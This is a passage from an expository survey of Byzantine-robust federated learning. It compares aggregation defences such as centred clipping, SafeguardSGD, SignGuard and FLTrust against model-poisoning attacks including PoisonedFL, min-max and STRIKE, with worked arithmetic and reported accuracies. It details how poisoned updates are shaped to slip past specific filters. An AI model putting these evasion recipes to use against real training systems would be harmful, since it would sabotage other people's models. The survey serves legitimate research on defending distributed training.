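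In both situations, the server receives about 590 copies of hx and ten copies of hx − 7.75. A rule that ignores who sent each update has to treat A and B alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The plain average settles at 0.129/h, which is right only in A, and the median goes to 0, which is right only in B. Running another thousand rounds would not help, because the server would face the same ambiguity in each one.

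The two situations can be told apart by the names of the workers who send the rare gradients. In situation A, all the workers send them in turn, and after 60 rounds about 380 workers will have sent at least one. In situation B, no more than 60 workers ever send one.

The proof needs at least 4(1 + log t) Byzantine workers to cover t rounds. Sixty workers cover 1.2 million rounds, but the 12 attackers in the earlier examples cover only seven. For small groups, the evidence comes from experiments, which show the same failure.

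The argument also assumes that the same workers are Byzantine throughout. If a different set could misbehave in each round, as in Xie, Koyejo and Gupta's 2019 tests, the false gradients in situation B could come from everyone, and no method would converge, even one with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues consider it reasonable to rule this out by registering all participants in advance.

### How a record exposes a steady push

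In the earlier example with a million parameters, the noise in an honest update has length 1. If one worker adds a push of length 0.024 to each of its updates, always in the same direction, the server has no real chance of finding it in a single round. But the server can add up everything each worker has sent and compare the totals. If all workers draw from the same data, the true gradient contributes equally to every total and drops out of the comparison. The push grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, while the noise partly cancels and grows only as √T.

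| Rounds | Total push | Total noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 1,736 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| 10,000 | 240 | 100 |

The accumulated push equals the accumulated noise when 0.024·T = √T, after about 1,700 rounds. A stronger push matches the noise sooner. Xu and colleagues' attackers shifted every coordinate by 0.3σ, a push of length 0.3 here, which would match the noise after 11 rounds.

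An attacker can stay hidden longer by pushing less, but its total push over T rounds must then stay below about √T, which reduces the harm it can do.

### Worker momentum

The server doesn't have to keep the record itself. In the method that Karimireddy and colleagues propose, each worker sends a running average of its own gradients instead of the latest one:

m_t = (1 − β) · g_t + β · m_{t−1}

where g_t is the worker's new gradient and β is a number between 0 and 1. Engineers already use this averaging, called momentum, to speed up training. With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten rounds. It multiplies the length of the noise by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) = 0.23, a 4.4-fold reduction. A batch 19 times as large would have the same effect, but momentum needs no extra gradients.

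Averaging does not weaken a steady push, so attackers gain nothing by averaging too. They can still send whatever they like, but the honest updates now lie closer together, so attackers can't deviate as far without standing out. The next table repeats the earlier calculation, in which attackers send updates of ordinary length directly against the gradient and the server takes a plain average.

| β | Length of the noise | Length of an honest update | Byzantine workers needed, out of 50 |
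|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no momentum) | 1 | 1.005 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 23 |

These figures assume that the true gradient hardly changes while the worker is averaging. At β = 0.99 the worker averages over about a hundred rounds. A real model moves in that time, so the average lags behind the current gradient.

The workers have to average their own updates over time before the server combines them. If the server averaged the combined results instead, it would only smooth an aggregate that the attackers had already shifted.

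Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum removes the error floor when the server combines it with a suitable robust rule. Over T rounds, the average squared length of the gradient is at most of the order of

√((dσ² / T) · (1/n + δ))

which goes to zero as T grows. With 50 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the second bracket is 0.26, compared with 0.02 when all are honest, so the same guarantee takes about 13 times as many rounds. The proof also requires β to move closer to 1 as the planned run gets longer, so it doesn't cover a fixed β of 0.9.

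### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues call a rule suitable if its error shrinks to zero as the share of Byzantine workers does. They showed that the median and Krum fail this test because both can go wrong even when every worker is honest. They trained a digit classifier on 16 workers with lopsided data, in which half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. Rules based on the median reached only 75 per cent accuracy, the combined share of the two most common classes, because they discarded the gradients from all the rarer digits as outliers.

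Norm clipping discards nothing, but it measures every update from zero. Centred clipping measures from the previous round's result instead:

1. The server takes the previous round's aggregate, v, as its reference point.
2. It computes how far each worker's update lies from v.
3. It shrinks any difference longer than a fixed radius τ until its length is τ.
4. It averages the differences and adds the result to v.

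As a formula, the new aggregate is

v + (1/n) · Σ (m_i − v) · min(1, τ / ‖m_i − v‖)

In the five-worker example, worker E sent the reversed update (−3, −4). If v is (3, 4) and τ is 1.5, the honest updates lie 1.4 from v and stay unchanged. E's update lies 10 away, so the server shrinks its difference from v from (−6, −8) to (−0.9, −1.2). The resulting step is (2.82, 3.76), with length 4.7, an improvement on the length of 3 left by norm clipping.

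The rule takes little computation because the server never compares pairs of updates, but its guarantee is weak. The proof holds only when at most a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, and even then it allows an error 20 times the typical distance between two honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to tighten the constants.

In practice, centred clipping did much better than that. The experiments trained a photograph classifier on 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, or 11 for the attack from *Fall of Empires*. Momentum improved nearly every rule tested. With momentum, centred clipping was nearly as accurate under both 2019 attacks as training without an attack.

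### Attackers who aim at the reference point

Özfatura and colleagues suspected that centred clipping's success depended on where attackers placed their false updates. Both 2019 attacks add a deviation to the current honest mean. Centred clipping measures from last round's aggregate instead, so it shrinks the false updates partly because they are built around a different point. But the server sends out the new model every round, so anyone who knows the learning rate can work out the last aggregate from the change in the model and place a false update right beside it.

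Their relocated attack does this and pushes at right angles to the reference. In the five-worker example, E could send (1.8, 4.9), which lies exactly 1.5 from v. The server would not clip it, and the aggregate would become (2.76, 4.18). The next round uses this aggregate as its reference point, so its clipping would be centred on a point the attack has already shifted. Centred clipping still filters by size, measured from the reference point instead of from zero, and it treats all directions from that point alike.

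A tight radius can even help the attackers. Suppose the million-parameter model uses β = 0.9, so the noise has length 0.23, and the server sets τ at 0.1. Clipping then shrinks every honest update's difference from v to less than half its length, but doesn't shrink a false update placed 0.1 from v. Twelve attackers out of 50 would then carry about 42 per cent of the weight instead of 24.

Özfatura and colleagues repeated the photograph test with 25 workers and five attackers. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent, with τ = 1 for centred clipping:

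| Attack | Rule | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough* | Centred clipping | 36.9 | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | Trimmed mean | 49.6 | 71.8 | 82.9 |
| Relocated | Centred clipping | 22.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| Relocated | Trimmed mean | 60.7 | 61.9 | 65.9 |

Most of centred clipping's protection against the older attack came from momentum, since without momentum it did worse than the trimmed mean. Against the relocated attack, centred clipping was still at 48.9 per cent with the strongest momentum. The trimmed mean did better, which makes sense because the attack was designed to beat a different rule.

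The damage depended heavily on the number of attackers. With β = 0.99, centred clipping kept 85.1 per cent accuracy against one attacker in 25, 79.6 against two and 65.9 against three. The tests assumed that the attackers knew the honest updates, but a version that chose its direction from the broadcast aggregate was also quite effective.

The same paper proposes a repair that makes the reference point hard to predict. The server divides the workers into small mixed groups and clips the groups' averages one after another, moving the reference point after each. With β = 0.9, this brought accuracy close to normal under all the attacks tested. However, the relocated attack in those tests still targeted the original, fixed reference, so the tests don't show whether the repair works against attackers who know about it. A later paper, *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and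 colleagues, 2024), combined a slow push with larger changes to the parameters that matter most to the network. This lowered accuracy by up to 55 per cent, even when all workers held the same kind of data.

### Running totals and eviction

Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, keep the record on the server, much as in the calculation with the totals. Their method, SafeguardSGD, works like this:

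1. The server adds each worker's update to two running totals, one over a short window of rounds and one over a longer window.
2. For each window, it finds a worker whose total lies close to the totals of more than half of all the workers, and uses that as the reference.
3. It evicts any worker whose total lies too far from the reference in either window.
4. It averages the updates of the workers that remain.

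This is again a limit on distance, but it applies to the sum of many updates. The threshold grows with the square root of the window's length, as honest noise does, so a steady push eventually crosses it. An attacker can behave well at first, but once the attack begins, its total grows in proportion to T. Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that honest workers are almost certainly never evicted, and that any remaining attacker can have only a small effect on training.

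Their experiment used ten workers, four of them Byzantine, and a photograph classifier that reached 91.7 per cent when it trained on the honest workers alone. The middle column below gives its accuracy, in per cent, when the attackers shifted every parameter by 0.3σ, as in *A Little Is Enough*:

| Rule | Shift of 0.3σ | Attack designed against SafeguardSGD |
|---|---|---|
| SafeguardSGD | 91.8 | 89.3 |
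| Zeno, which tests updates on a little data of the server's own | 33.4 | 74.5 |
| Geometric median | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| Krum | 21.5 | 12.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 21.4 | 21.4 |

Krum isn't designed for four attackers out of ten, but even with three it reached only 22.4 per cent accuracy. SafeguardSGD caught all the attackers in this test and lost no accuracy.

The last column is more informative because the attackers there knew the defence. They reversed the gradient and scaled it to 0.6 of its length, just small enough to avoid eviction. Six honest workers sending g and four attackers sending −0.6g average to 0.36g, so the model still moved in the right direction, but at about a third of the speed. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points. When the attackers raised the factor to 0.7, the server began to evict some of them and accuracy recovered to 92.1 per cent. On a harder task with 100 classes,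 the 0.6 version did more damage, leaving accuracy at 60.0 per cent, compared with 68.0 under the 0.3σ shift.

Two conditions make these results easier to get. The server needs thresholds, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues chose by running the task on an honest worker beforehand. Their proof also assumes that no honest gradient lies farther than a fixed distance from the true one, while Karimireddy and colleagues limit only the average squared distance. In return, the slowdown caused by the attackers falls from the order of δ to δ². Ignoring constants, training with 12 Byzantine workers out of 50 takes about four times as many rounds as with none, instead of 13 times as many.

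In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator*, Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in a more practical setting, training a model to recognise indoor fires from camera images with five clients, one of them malicious. SafeguardSGD evicted an attacker that sent −0.1 times its gradient after about six rounds, and one that sent half its gradient after about 17. Krum and centred clipping never evict anyone, and Krum chose the half-gradient attacker's update in about 35 per cent of rounds.

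Final accuracy against the half-gradient attacker was almost the same, though, at 95.4 per cent for Krum, 95.3 for centred clipping and 95.5 for SafeguardSGD. This is expected, because a halved gradient still points the right way, and one such client in five shortens the average step by only a tenth. The test is good evidence that running totals find persistent oddities quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether finding them matters. The weakest attacks, which kept at least 80 per cent of the gradient, went undetected and did no measurable harm.

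### One random direction, held throughout

The attacks so far need some idea of what honest workers are sending. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) asked how effective an attack could be using only consistency between rounds. They first measured how many parameters in older attacks' false updates changed sign from one round to the next. In MPAF, Cao and Gong's fake-phone attack, more than 35 per cent did. In another attack, the figure was about 10 per cent for the first thousand rounds or so, when the attack did serious damage, and more than 40 per cent later, when the model recovered.

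The PoisonedFL attack picks one random direction at the start and keeps it until the end, rather than trying to oppose the gradient. A model that moves far enough in almost any random direction stops working, so the attackers don't need to know anything about the honest data. They watch the models the server sends out to see whether the parameters are drifting in the chosen direction. If not, they assume that a defence is filtering out their updates and make them smaller.

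The main experiments had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so a sixth of the clients were fake. If each fake client sends an update of the maximum length M, together they move the average by M/6 per round. Over 1,000 rounds in the same direction, they would move the model 167M, compared with only about 5M if the direction were chosen at random each round. The real distances are shorter because the honest clients counteract the drift, but over 90 per cent of the parameters did end up moving the way the attackers had chosen.

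Xie, Fang and Gong used five datasets: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, shopping records, small photographs and handwritten characters. In each round the server selected a tenth of the clients. The table shows the percentage of test examples that the final model got wrong when the server used a norm limit:

| Task | No attack | *A Little Is Enough* | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.3 | 2.5 | 90.3 |
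| Clothing | 15.6 | 16.0 | 86.3 |
| Shopping records | 8.3 | 9.0 | 70.7 |
| Photographs | 35.0 | 36.0 | 90.0 |
| Characters | 26.2 | 26.5 | 95.5 |

Guessing gives an error of 90 per cent on the ten-class tasks. The older attack had almost no effect here, although its attackers could see every honest update. Against the norm limit, PoisonedFL didn't need to adjust the size of its updates. A version that always sent enormous updates did about as well, because clipping shortened them without changing their direction.

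The other seven defences were MultiKrum, the median, the trimmed mean, FLTrust, FLAME, FLCert and FLDetector. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from its own clean data, FLAME groups updates by direction before clipping them, and FLCert trains several models on separate groups of clients and combines their predictions by voting. PoisonedFL raised the error by 16 to 91 percentage points in all 45 combinations of rule and dataset, including those that used the plain average. In 29 of them, the model was no better, or barely better, than guessing. The smallest increase was for FLAME on the shopping records, from 12.3 to 28.1 per cent.

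FLDetector is the most interesting failure because it uses clients' past updates. It looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, assuming that honest clients always work from the same data while attackers fabricate their updates. PoisonedFL's updates are very consistent, and the error under FLDetector was at least 90 per cent on all five tasks.

Xie, Fang and Gong then built detectors against their own attack. One counted how often each client's parameters changed sign between consecutive rounds and removed clients with unusually few changes. It identified the fake clients accurately at first. The researchers then adapted the attack to flip a small random share of the signs in every round. Once this share passed about 8 per cent, detection accuracy fell to zero while the model stayed broken. Another detector flagged clients that sent nearly identical updates in the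 same round, but adding random noise to the updates also defeated it. A third defence shortened the model's total movement at the end of training. This lowered the error, but it remained high because the movement still pointed in the wrong direction.

None of these defences keeps running totals and evicts clients based on them, as SafeguardSGD does. Such totals should reveal a push in a constant direction, but detection would be harder here than in a data centre. Because the phones hold heterogeneous data, an honest client's updates also lean the same way every round, so its total drifts in proportion to the number of rounds, T, too. Each client also took part in only one round in ten.

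There are other reasons to be cautious about the headline numbers. They come from tests in which a sixth of all clients were fake, a very large share compared with the 0.1 per cent or less at which Shejwalkar and colleagues found slow poisoning weak. With only 5 per cent fake clients, PoisonedFL still broke most of the defences on photographs, but not MultiKrum or FLAME. *XFED* (2026), which compares many attacks in a different set-up, ranks PoisonedFL among the most damaging against a plain average but among the least damaging against MultiKrum, centred clipping and FLTrust. The attack's success against rules that reject whole updates evidently depends on the details of the system.

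### What a memory costs

A server that runs SafeguardSGD stores two totals for every worker, each as long as the model. With 50 workers, that is 100 million numbers, or about 400 megabytes, for a model with a million parameters, which is trivial, but 400 gigabytes for one with a billion. With a million phones and a million parameters, it is eight terabytes, mostly for phones that take part only once. Momentum instead has each worker store one extra vector, but a phone that takes part only once has no past updates to average. In the fire-detection system, the clients take turns as coordinator, so each coordinator also has to hand the whole record to the next. A malicious client can briefly become coordinator before it is evicted, as happened in one of the tests.

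The record is also useless if workers can change their names. Rules without memory seem to offer more protection, since they only need a limit on the number of false updates in each round, whoever sends them. Allen-Zhu and colleagues point this out, but reply that the attack from *A Little Is Enough* defeats such rules anyway. Their own method can readmit every worker and restart the record at the end of each long window. With resets every six passes over the data, it still worked under the 0.3σ shift, and it can tolerate good and bad workers swapping identities that often.

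*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) warns of malicious clients that disconnect and come back with a new strategy. The push of length 0.024 takes about 1,700 rounds to stand out from the noise, so an attacker who rejoined under a new name every thousand rounds would always leave before then. Registration prevents this when the clients are hospitals or banks, and Xie, Fang and Gong accept that their attack is harder to carry out in that setting. An app that anyone can install has no equally simple check.

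Secure aggregation makes the choice even harder, because the server learns only the sum of the updates and can't keep a total for each worker. Karimireddy and colleagues note that centred clipping can still run, since its single pass needs only a sum of clipped differences. But if the workers do the clipping themselves, as in RoFL, the server has to tell them the reference point, which an attacker needs for the relocated attack.

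## 2021–2026: Filters that check direction, and honest workers who disagree

Even a server that keeps no record of individual workers receives a full vector from each of them every round, but a size filter uses only the vector's length. Since 2021, researchers have built filters that also use the signs of the parameters, the directions in which the updates vary together, or a gradient that the server computes from its own data. These filters leave attackers much less room than a limit on length does when all workers hold similar data, but they often remove honest workers when those workers disagree with each other.

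### Counting signs

The attack from *A Little Is Enough* subtracts the same multiple of σ from every parameter, which changes how many values are positive. In the million-parameter example, suppose μ is 0.0001 in half of the parameters and −0.0001 in the other half. The noise is much larger than μ, so about 50 per cent of the values in an honest update are positive. If the attackers send μ − 0.3σ, every value is negative. Even if they add as much noise as honest updates contain, only 38 per cent are positive. A server that checks 100,000 randomly chosen parameters can estimate the percentage with a typical error of 0.16 percentage points, so it can easily detect the difference.

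Xu and colleagues built a filter called SignGuard on this idea:

1. The server finds the median norm and discards updates shorter than a tenth of it or longer than three times it.
2. It picks a random tenth of the parameters and counts the share of positive, negative and zero values in each update.
3. It groups updates with similar shares and keeps the largest group.
4. It clips the updates that pass both tests to the median norm and averages them.

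With SignGuard, the server doesn't need to know how many attackers there are. In the photograph test where the 0.3σ shift had cut accuracy to 55.9 per cent under plain averaging, SignGuard kept it at 92.9 per cent, almost the same as without an attack.

The size filter still helps. Xu and colleagues tested the components separately against reversed gradients. With grouping alone, accuracy was 25.3 per cent when the attackers made their updates 100 times as long. With the size threshold alone, it was 44.5 per cent when the reversed gradients were three times as long, the most the threshold allows. With both checks, accuracy was 92.4 per cent.

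SignGuard is much weaker against a reversed gradient of ordinary length. When half of the values are positive, reversing every sign leaves the numbers of positive and negative values unchanged. In the photograph test, SignGuard accepted 39 per cent of the reversed updates and discarded 31 per cent of the honest ones, and accuracy fell to 88.6 per cent. A variant that also compares each update's direction with an estimate of the correct one, such as the previous round's aggregate, accepted only 10 per cent of the reversed updates.

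An attacker who knows about the sign counts can do better. In the example, it can push each parameter by 0.3σ against the sign of μ, down in one half of the parameters and up in the other. With noise added, 50 per cent of the false update's values are positive, as in the honest updates. Twelve such attackers among 50 workers would reduce the movement along μ from 0.1 to 0.028. Xu and colleagues left attacks designed against SignGuard to future work.

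### A direction that the attackers share

The 12 attackers in that example differ from the honest workers in the same direction. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a defence in 2021, called divide-and-conquer, that looks for such a direction:

1. The server picks a random subset of the parameters and subtracts the average update from each update.
2. It finds the main axis, the direction along which the updates vary most.
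3. It scores each update by its squared distance from the average along that axis.
4. It removes the highest-scoring updates, as many as it expects there to be attackers, and averages the rest. It can repeat the procedure with other subsets and keep only the updates that survive every time.

Any filter that compares workers with each other can catch the 12 attackers in the original 50-worker attack, because they all send the same vector. Adding noise of length 0.1, which was enough to fool Krum, only moves their vectors 0.14 apart, while two honest updates are 1.41 apart. To look ordinary, each attacker has to add noise as long as an honest worker's and hide a push of length s in it.

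The size of s is limited by how well the server can detect the attackers' common push. The server can subtract the average from every update and take the inner product of each pair. For two honest workers the result is close to zero, with a typical error of σ²√d = 0.001. For two attackers with a common push it is about s². At s = 0.024 that is 0.0006, which is smaller than the error, so no single pair is enough to identify them. Twelve attackers form 66 pairs, and the sum over those pairs is 4.8 standard deviations above zero. But the server doesn't know which 12 workers to check. There are 121 billion possible groups of 12, and about 100,000 of them would have a sum that large by chance.

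Finding the main axis is a way of weighing all the pairs at once. The attackers add a strength of f·s² along their direction, and the noise produces a main axis of its own. For large numbers of workers, random matrix theory gives a sharp threshold. The attackers' direction starts to affect the main axis only when f·s² exceeds σ²√(nd), which means

s > σ · (nd)^¼ / √f

With 50 workers, 12 attackers, a million parameters and σ = 0.001, this threshold is 0.024. The change there is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, after the three mathematicians who proved a version of it in 2005. The result assumes Gaussian noise that is independent and equally strong in every coordinate, and here also that all honest workers have the same mean. With only 50 workers, the transition is somewhat gradual.

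The original push was 1.1 long, so a spectral test, which looks for a direction in which the updates vary unusually widely, would expose it easily. If the 12 attackers limit their push to 0.024, they shift the average by 0.24 × 0.024 ≈ 0.006. The model then moves 0.094 along μ instead of 0.1, a loss of about 6 per cent, whereas a size filter let the same 12 workers drive it backwards. The protection weakens near convergence. Once μ is shorter than 0.006, the hidden push is enough to reverse the average movement, and only a method that compares many rounds, such as running totals, has a chance of detecting it.

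Checking only a subset of the parameters saves computation but raises the threshold. In one published set of tests, the server checked 1,000 parameters in a single pass. If the model has a million parameters and μ is spread evenly across them, these settings raise the longest hidden push to 0.14 and the loss of speed to one third.

### What the spectral test missed in practice

Xu and colleagues also tested divide-and-conquer. The table shows percentage accuracy on photographs, with 10 attackers among 50 workers. ByzMean is their hybrid attack from the earlier tests.

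| Attack | MultiKrum | Divide-and-conquer | SignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Shift of 0.3σ | 42.6 | 47.4 | 92.9 |
| ByzMean | 50.4 | 36.6 | 92.5 |
| Reversed gradient | 92.4 | 84.8 | 88.6 |

The second row is surprising because a shift of 0.3σ in every parameter adds up to a large shift in one direction. If the noise were independent and Gaussian, a subset of about 100 parameters would be enough to expose it. The filter did work on handwritten digits, with 99.1 per cent accuracy. In the larger photograph network, the noise probably varies much more in some directions than in others, which can hide the attackers' shift.

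ByzMean exploits the step in which the server subtracts the average. Half of the attackers send updates exactly equal to the average, so those updates get a score of zero, the lowest possible. If the server then removes ten updates, at least five of them come from honest workers.

Estimating the main directions from the current round also lets the attackers influence the estimate. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, take them from the past instead. Their server works as follows:

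1. It stores the last 50 aggregates, drops the longest and shortest tenth, and finds the main directions along which the rest vary.
2. It reduces each new update to its components in those directions.
3. It runs Krum's scoring on the reduced updates and keeps the best n − f − 2.
4. It discards any update with too large a remainder outside the main directions, and averages the others. The limit is the 98th percentile of the remainders of the stored aggregates.

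The last step compares individual updates with averages, which are much less noisy. In the 50-worker example, an honest update has noise of length 1 and an aggregate of the honest updates has noise of length 0.16, so every honest update would fail. The server then falls back on the one update with the smallest remainder, which an attacker can supply by sending less noise.

Tripathi and colleagues compared nine rules on photographs, using 100 workers with very uneven data. The server selected ten workers a round, two of them Byzantine. The figures are average accuracy over the whole of training, in per cent:

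| Situation | SpectralKrum | Divide-and-conquer | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 44.5 | 51.6 | 57.8 |
| Attackers train on wrong labels | 39.0 | 50.5 | 57.1 |
| Reversed gradient | 49.7 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| Attack designed against spectral filters | 49.7 | 51.1 | 39.6 |

In the last attack, the attackers estimate the main directions from the models that the server broadcasts, and put most of their malicious change in those directions. The spectral rules held up better against it than the geometric median did, but they lost accuracy even without an attack. SpectralKrum also took 1.3 seconds a round, compared with 0.008 for MultiKrum. It failed against wrong labels because the resulting updates stay inside the normal directions, and Tripathi and colleagues report that it has no consistent advantage there. Plain Krum averaged 26.8 per cent accuracy even without attackers, so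 uneven data alone was enough to make it fail.

### Comparing updates with clean data

A server with a little trustworthy data can compute a gradient itself. FLTrust, which PoisonedFL defeated in the tests described earlier, uses that gradient as a reference:

1. The server computes its own update, u_0, from the clean data.
2. It gives each worker a weight equal to the cosine similarity between that worker's update and u_0, or zero if the similarity is negative.
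3. It rescales every update to the length of u_0 and takes the weighted average.

In the 50-worker example, suppose the server's own batch is as large as a worker's. The inner product of u_0 with an honest update is then about 0.01, with a typical error of 0.001, so every honest worker gets a positive weight. An attacker sending −1.005 along μ has an inner product of −0.1 and gets zero weight. This is a better result than any rule achieved in the earlier comparison.

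The protection works only while the gradient is long enough. If μ shrinks to 0.01, the inner product of two honest updates shrinks to 0.0001, well below the error. About 46 per cent of honest workers then get a weight of zero by chance, and the rest get weights that mostly reflect the server's noise. With a larger clean batch, the gradient can shrink further before this happens.

The clean data must also resemble the workers' data. *FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier tests in which FLTrust did poorly when the two differed. Tripathi and colleagues add that the operator of a phone network may have no labelled data, and that collecting some undermines the reason for training on phones.

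A more economical use of clean data comes from Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*. A few dozen clean examples can't pin down a million numbers, but they can pin down five. So the server uses them only where the workers are least reliable:

1. It discards updates above a generous size limit. This step mainly simplifies the proof.
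2. It finds the p directions along which the updates vary most. If the variation in even the weakest of them exceeds a cut-off, it removes updates at random, choosing extreme ones more often, and repeats.
3. Within those p directions, it takes the estimate from the clean data. For everything else, it takes the average of the remaining updates.

An attacker gains little from a long push in a shared direction, because the push makes that direction one of the p directions that the clean data covers. The method works even when most workers are Byzantine. Its error doesn't grow with √d, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can reduce this error by more than a constant factor.

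The proof needs roughly d/α workers, where d is the number of parameters and α is the honest share. For a million parameters, with 38 of every 50 workers honest, that is about 1.3 million workers. The proof also requires p, the number of directions, to be more than 8/α, but the experiments used smaller values. With 500 workers, 400 of them Byzantine, p should be more than 40, and the tests used five. The method still beat Zeno and another rule based on clean data, both on artificial data and on handwritten digits. Its lead on artificial data grew as the number of parameters rose from 20 to 100. The only attacks in these tests were random noise and reversed gradients, so the results don't show how the method would handle a carefully hidden attack. All workers and the server drew from the same data.

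### Attacks that measure the honest spread

Once workers hold different data, honest updates spread out in systematic ways, and an attacker can use the extra space. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's min-max and min-sum attacks find the room automatically. All attackers send

μ + γ·p

where p is a harmful direction, such as the reverse of μ or the negative of the standard deviations. They then choose the largest γ that satisfies a limit:

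- In min-max, the false update may lie no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates lie from each other.
- In min-sum, the sum of its squared distances to all honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for any honest worker.

In the 50-worker example, two honest updates are √2 apart, and a false update is √(γ² + 1) from an honest one. Min-max therefore allows γ = 1, and min-sum allows γ = 0.97. Twelve attackers who reverse μ this way move the average along μ by −0.14 with min-max and −0.13 with min-sum.

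One unusual honest worker can change this. Suppose its data shifts its update by 1, at right angles to μ. Min-max still allows only γ = 1, because the false update must also stay close enough to the unusual worker's update. Min-sum now allows 1.38, because the unusual worker's large sum of squared distances to the other honest updates sets the limit, and the average moves by −0.23. The false updates have norm 1.28, so a size filter at 1.5 times the median norm would pass them.

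In tests by Xu and colleagues, where all workers had similar data, the min-max attack cut accuracy on photographs to 21.2 per cent with MultiKrum and 29.9 per cent with Bulyan. Accuracy with SignGuard stayed at 92.6 per cent because this version of the attack subtracted a multiple of σ from every coordinate, which changed the sign counts.

Zheng and colleagues found a realistic setting in which min-max did little harm even to a plain average. Their phones trained for five passes over their own data before reporting, whereas many earlier tests used one pass or a single gradient. They considered the version that reverses μ. Its false update is −λμ, with

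λ = γ/‖μ‖ − 1

In the 50-worker example, λ is 9 because the noise is ten times as long as the gradient. After five passes, honest updates are probably much more alike, and on shopping records λ stayed between −1 and 2. With a fifth of the workers malicious, the average is (0.8 − 0.2λ)μ, so the model moves at 40 per cent of its normal speed at λ = 2 and stops at λ = 4. Tests with fixed values of λ agree with this arithmetic. The plain average scored 85.5 per cent without an attack, 62.3 at λ = 3, 18.4 at λ = 4 and 0.4 at λ = 5.

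Zheng and colleagues say the same of min-sum, but the finding doesn't hold everywhere. Zhao, Shi and colleagues, in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, also used five local passes for photographs, with 1,000 workers, a tenth of whom reported each round. Min-max cut the plain average's accuracy to 47.8 per cent, and min-sum cut it to 10.0 per cent, the same as random guessing. On the digits, with two local passes, accuracy stayed above 95 per cent under both attacks.

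### Copying an honest worker

In 2022, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi described an attack that needs no false values. The attackers pick one honest worker and send copies of its update. In the 50-worker example, 12 copies mean that its update is counted 13 times out of 50, so it makes up 26 per cent of the average instead of 2.6 per cent.

If all workers have the same kind of data, copying one honest worker's updates mostly adds noise. If the chosen worker has photographs of only two kinds of object, the model learns those two at the expense of the others. Identical copies are easy to spot, but the attackers can add a little noise to them. A filter that checks the content of each update separately can't reject the copies without rejecting the original too.

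Mimicry has been a moderate threat in experiments. In *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), it was the strongest of six older attacks against centred clipping on photographs, where it reduced accuracy to 51.0 per cent. On handwritten characters it was among the weakest against most rules. The paper's main contribution is a stronger attack called STRIKE.

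### Hiding in the majority

Most robust rules assume that updates close together are probably honest. Liu and colleagues plotted honest updates from workers with heterogeneous data and found a dense group well away from the average of all honest updates. The rules are meant to estimate that average, which also depends on the scattered updates outside the group.

Take ten workers, two of them Byzantine, and a model with one parameter. Six honest workers send −1, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and two with rarer data send 12. The honest mean is 3. STRIKE proceeds in two stages:

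1. The attackers compute the honest median, here 0.5, and move from the mean towards it. They pick the n − 2f honest updates that lie farthest in that direction, which are the six near zero.
2. They start from the average of this group, 0, and move away from the honest mean until they would lie farther from a group member than any two members lie from each other. That limit is −1, so both attackers send −1.

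The server now has eight values between −1 and 1, and two at 12. A filter that removes the two most isolated updates removes the two honest workers with rare data. The remaining values average −0.25, so the model moves the wrong way, although the attackers sent exactly what two honest workers had sent. The trimmed mean and the median give 0. A plain average gives 2.2, so it again does better than the robust rules against an attack of ordinary size.

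Liu and colleagues made a fifth of the workers Byzantine. The table compares STRIKE with the most damaging of the six older attacks, by the accuracy each left in per cent:

| Rule | Characters: older attack | Characters: STRIKE | Photographs: older attack | Photographs: STRIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-conquer | 75.4 | 17.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 |
| Centred clipping | 72.1 | 18.9 | 51.0 | 50.7 |
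| MultiKrum | 62.1 | 22.1 | 47.6 | 42.9 |
| Median | 58.4 | 55.2 | 49.2 | 48.3 |

On the characters, where each worker holds one person's handwriting, STRIKE broke the rule that had resisted the older attacks best. On the photographs, which the researchers divided unevenly by class, it gained less than two points against three of these four rules. They suspect that the handwriting data is more skewed, but they didn't measure this. STRIKE's advantage also shrank as they made the workers' data more alike.

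The comparison somewhat favours STRIKE, because Liu and colleagues tried eight strengths for their own attack and reported the lowest accuracy, while they ran several of the older attacks at one fixed setting. The extra tuning could explain a gap of one or two points, but not a gap of 58.

Two general fixes for uneven data did not stop STRIKE. Bucketing averages small random groups of updates before applying a robust rule, and nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with an average of the updates closest to it. On a 12-class set of photographs, mixing combined with divide-and-conquer reached 38.9 per cent accuracy under STRIKE, compared with 53.7 per cent under the most damaging of the three older attacks in that test. Mixing can make matters worse for a worker in the minority, because its nearest neighbours may include members of the majority.

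### One filter, two very different results

Published scores for these defences depend heavily on the setting. Xu and colleagues measured 92.6 per cent for SignGuard under the min-max attack on photographs. Zhao and colleagues measured 10.7 per cent with the same network design but 1,000 workers and uneven data. In Zhao's tests, SignGuard still scored about 88 per cent under min-sum and 89 per cent under the shift from *A Little Is Enough*, so even closely related attacks had very different effects.

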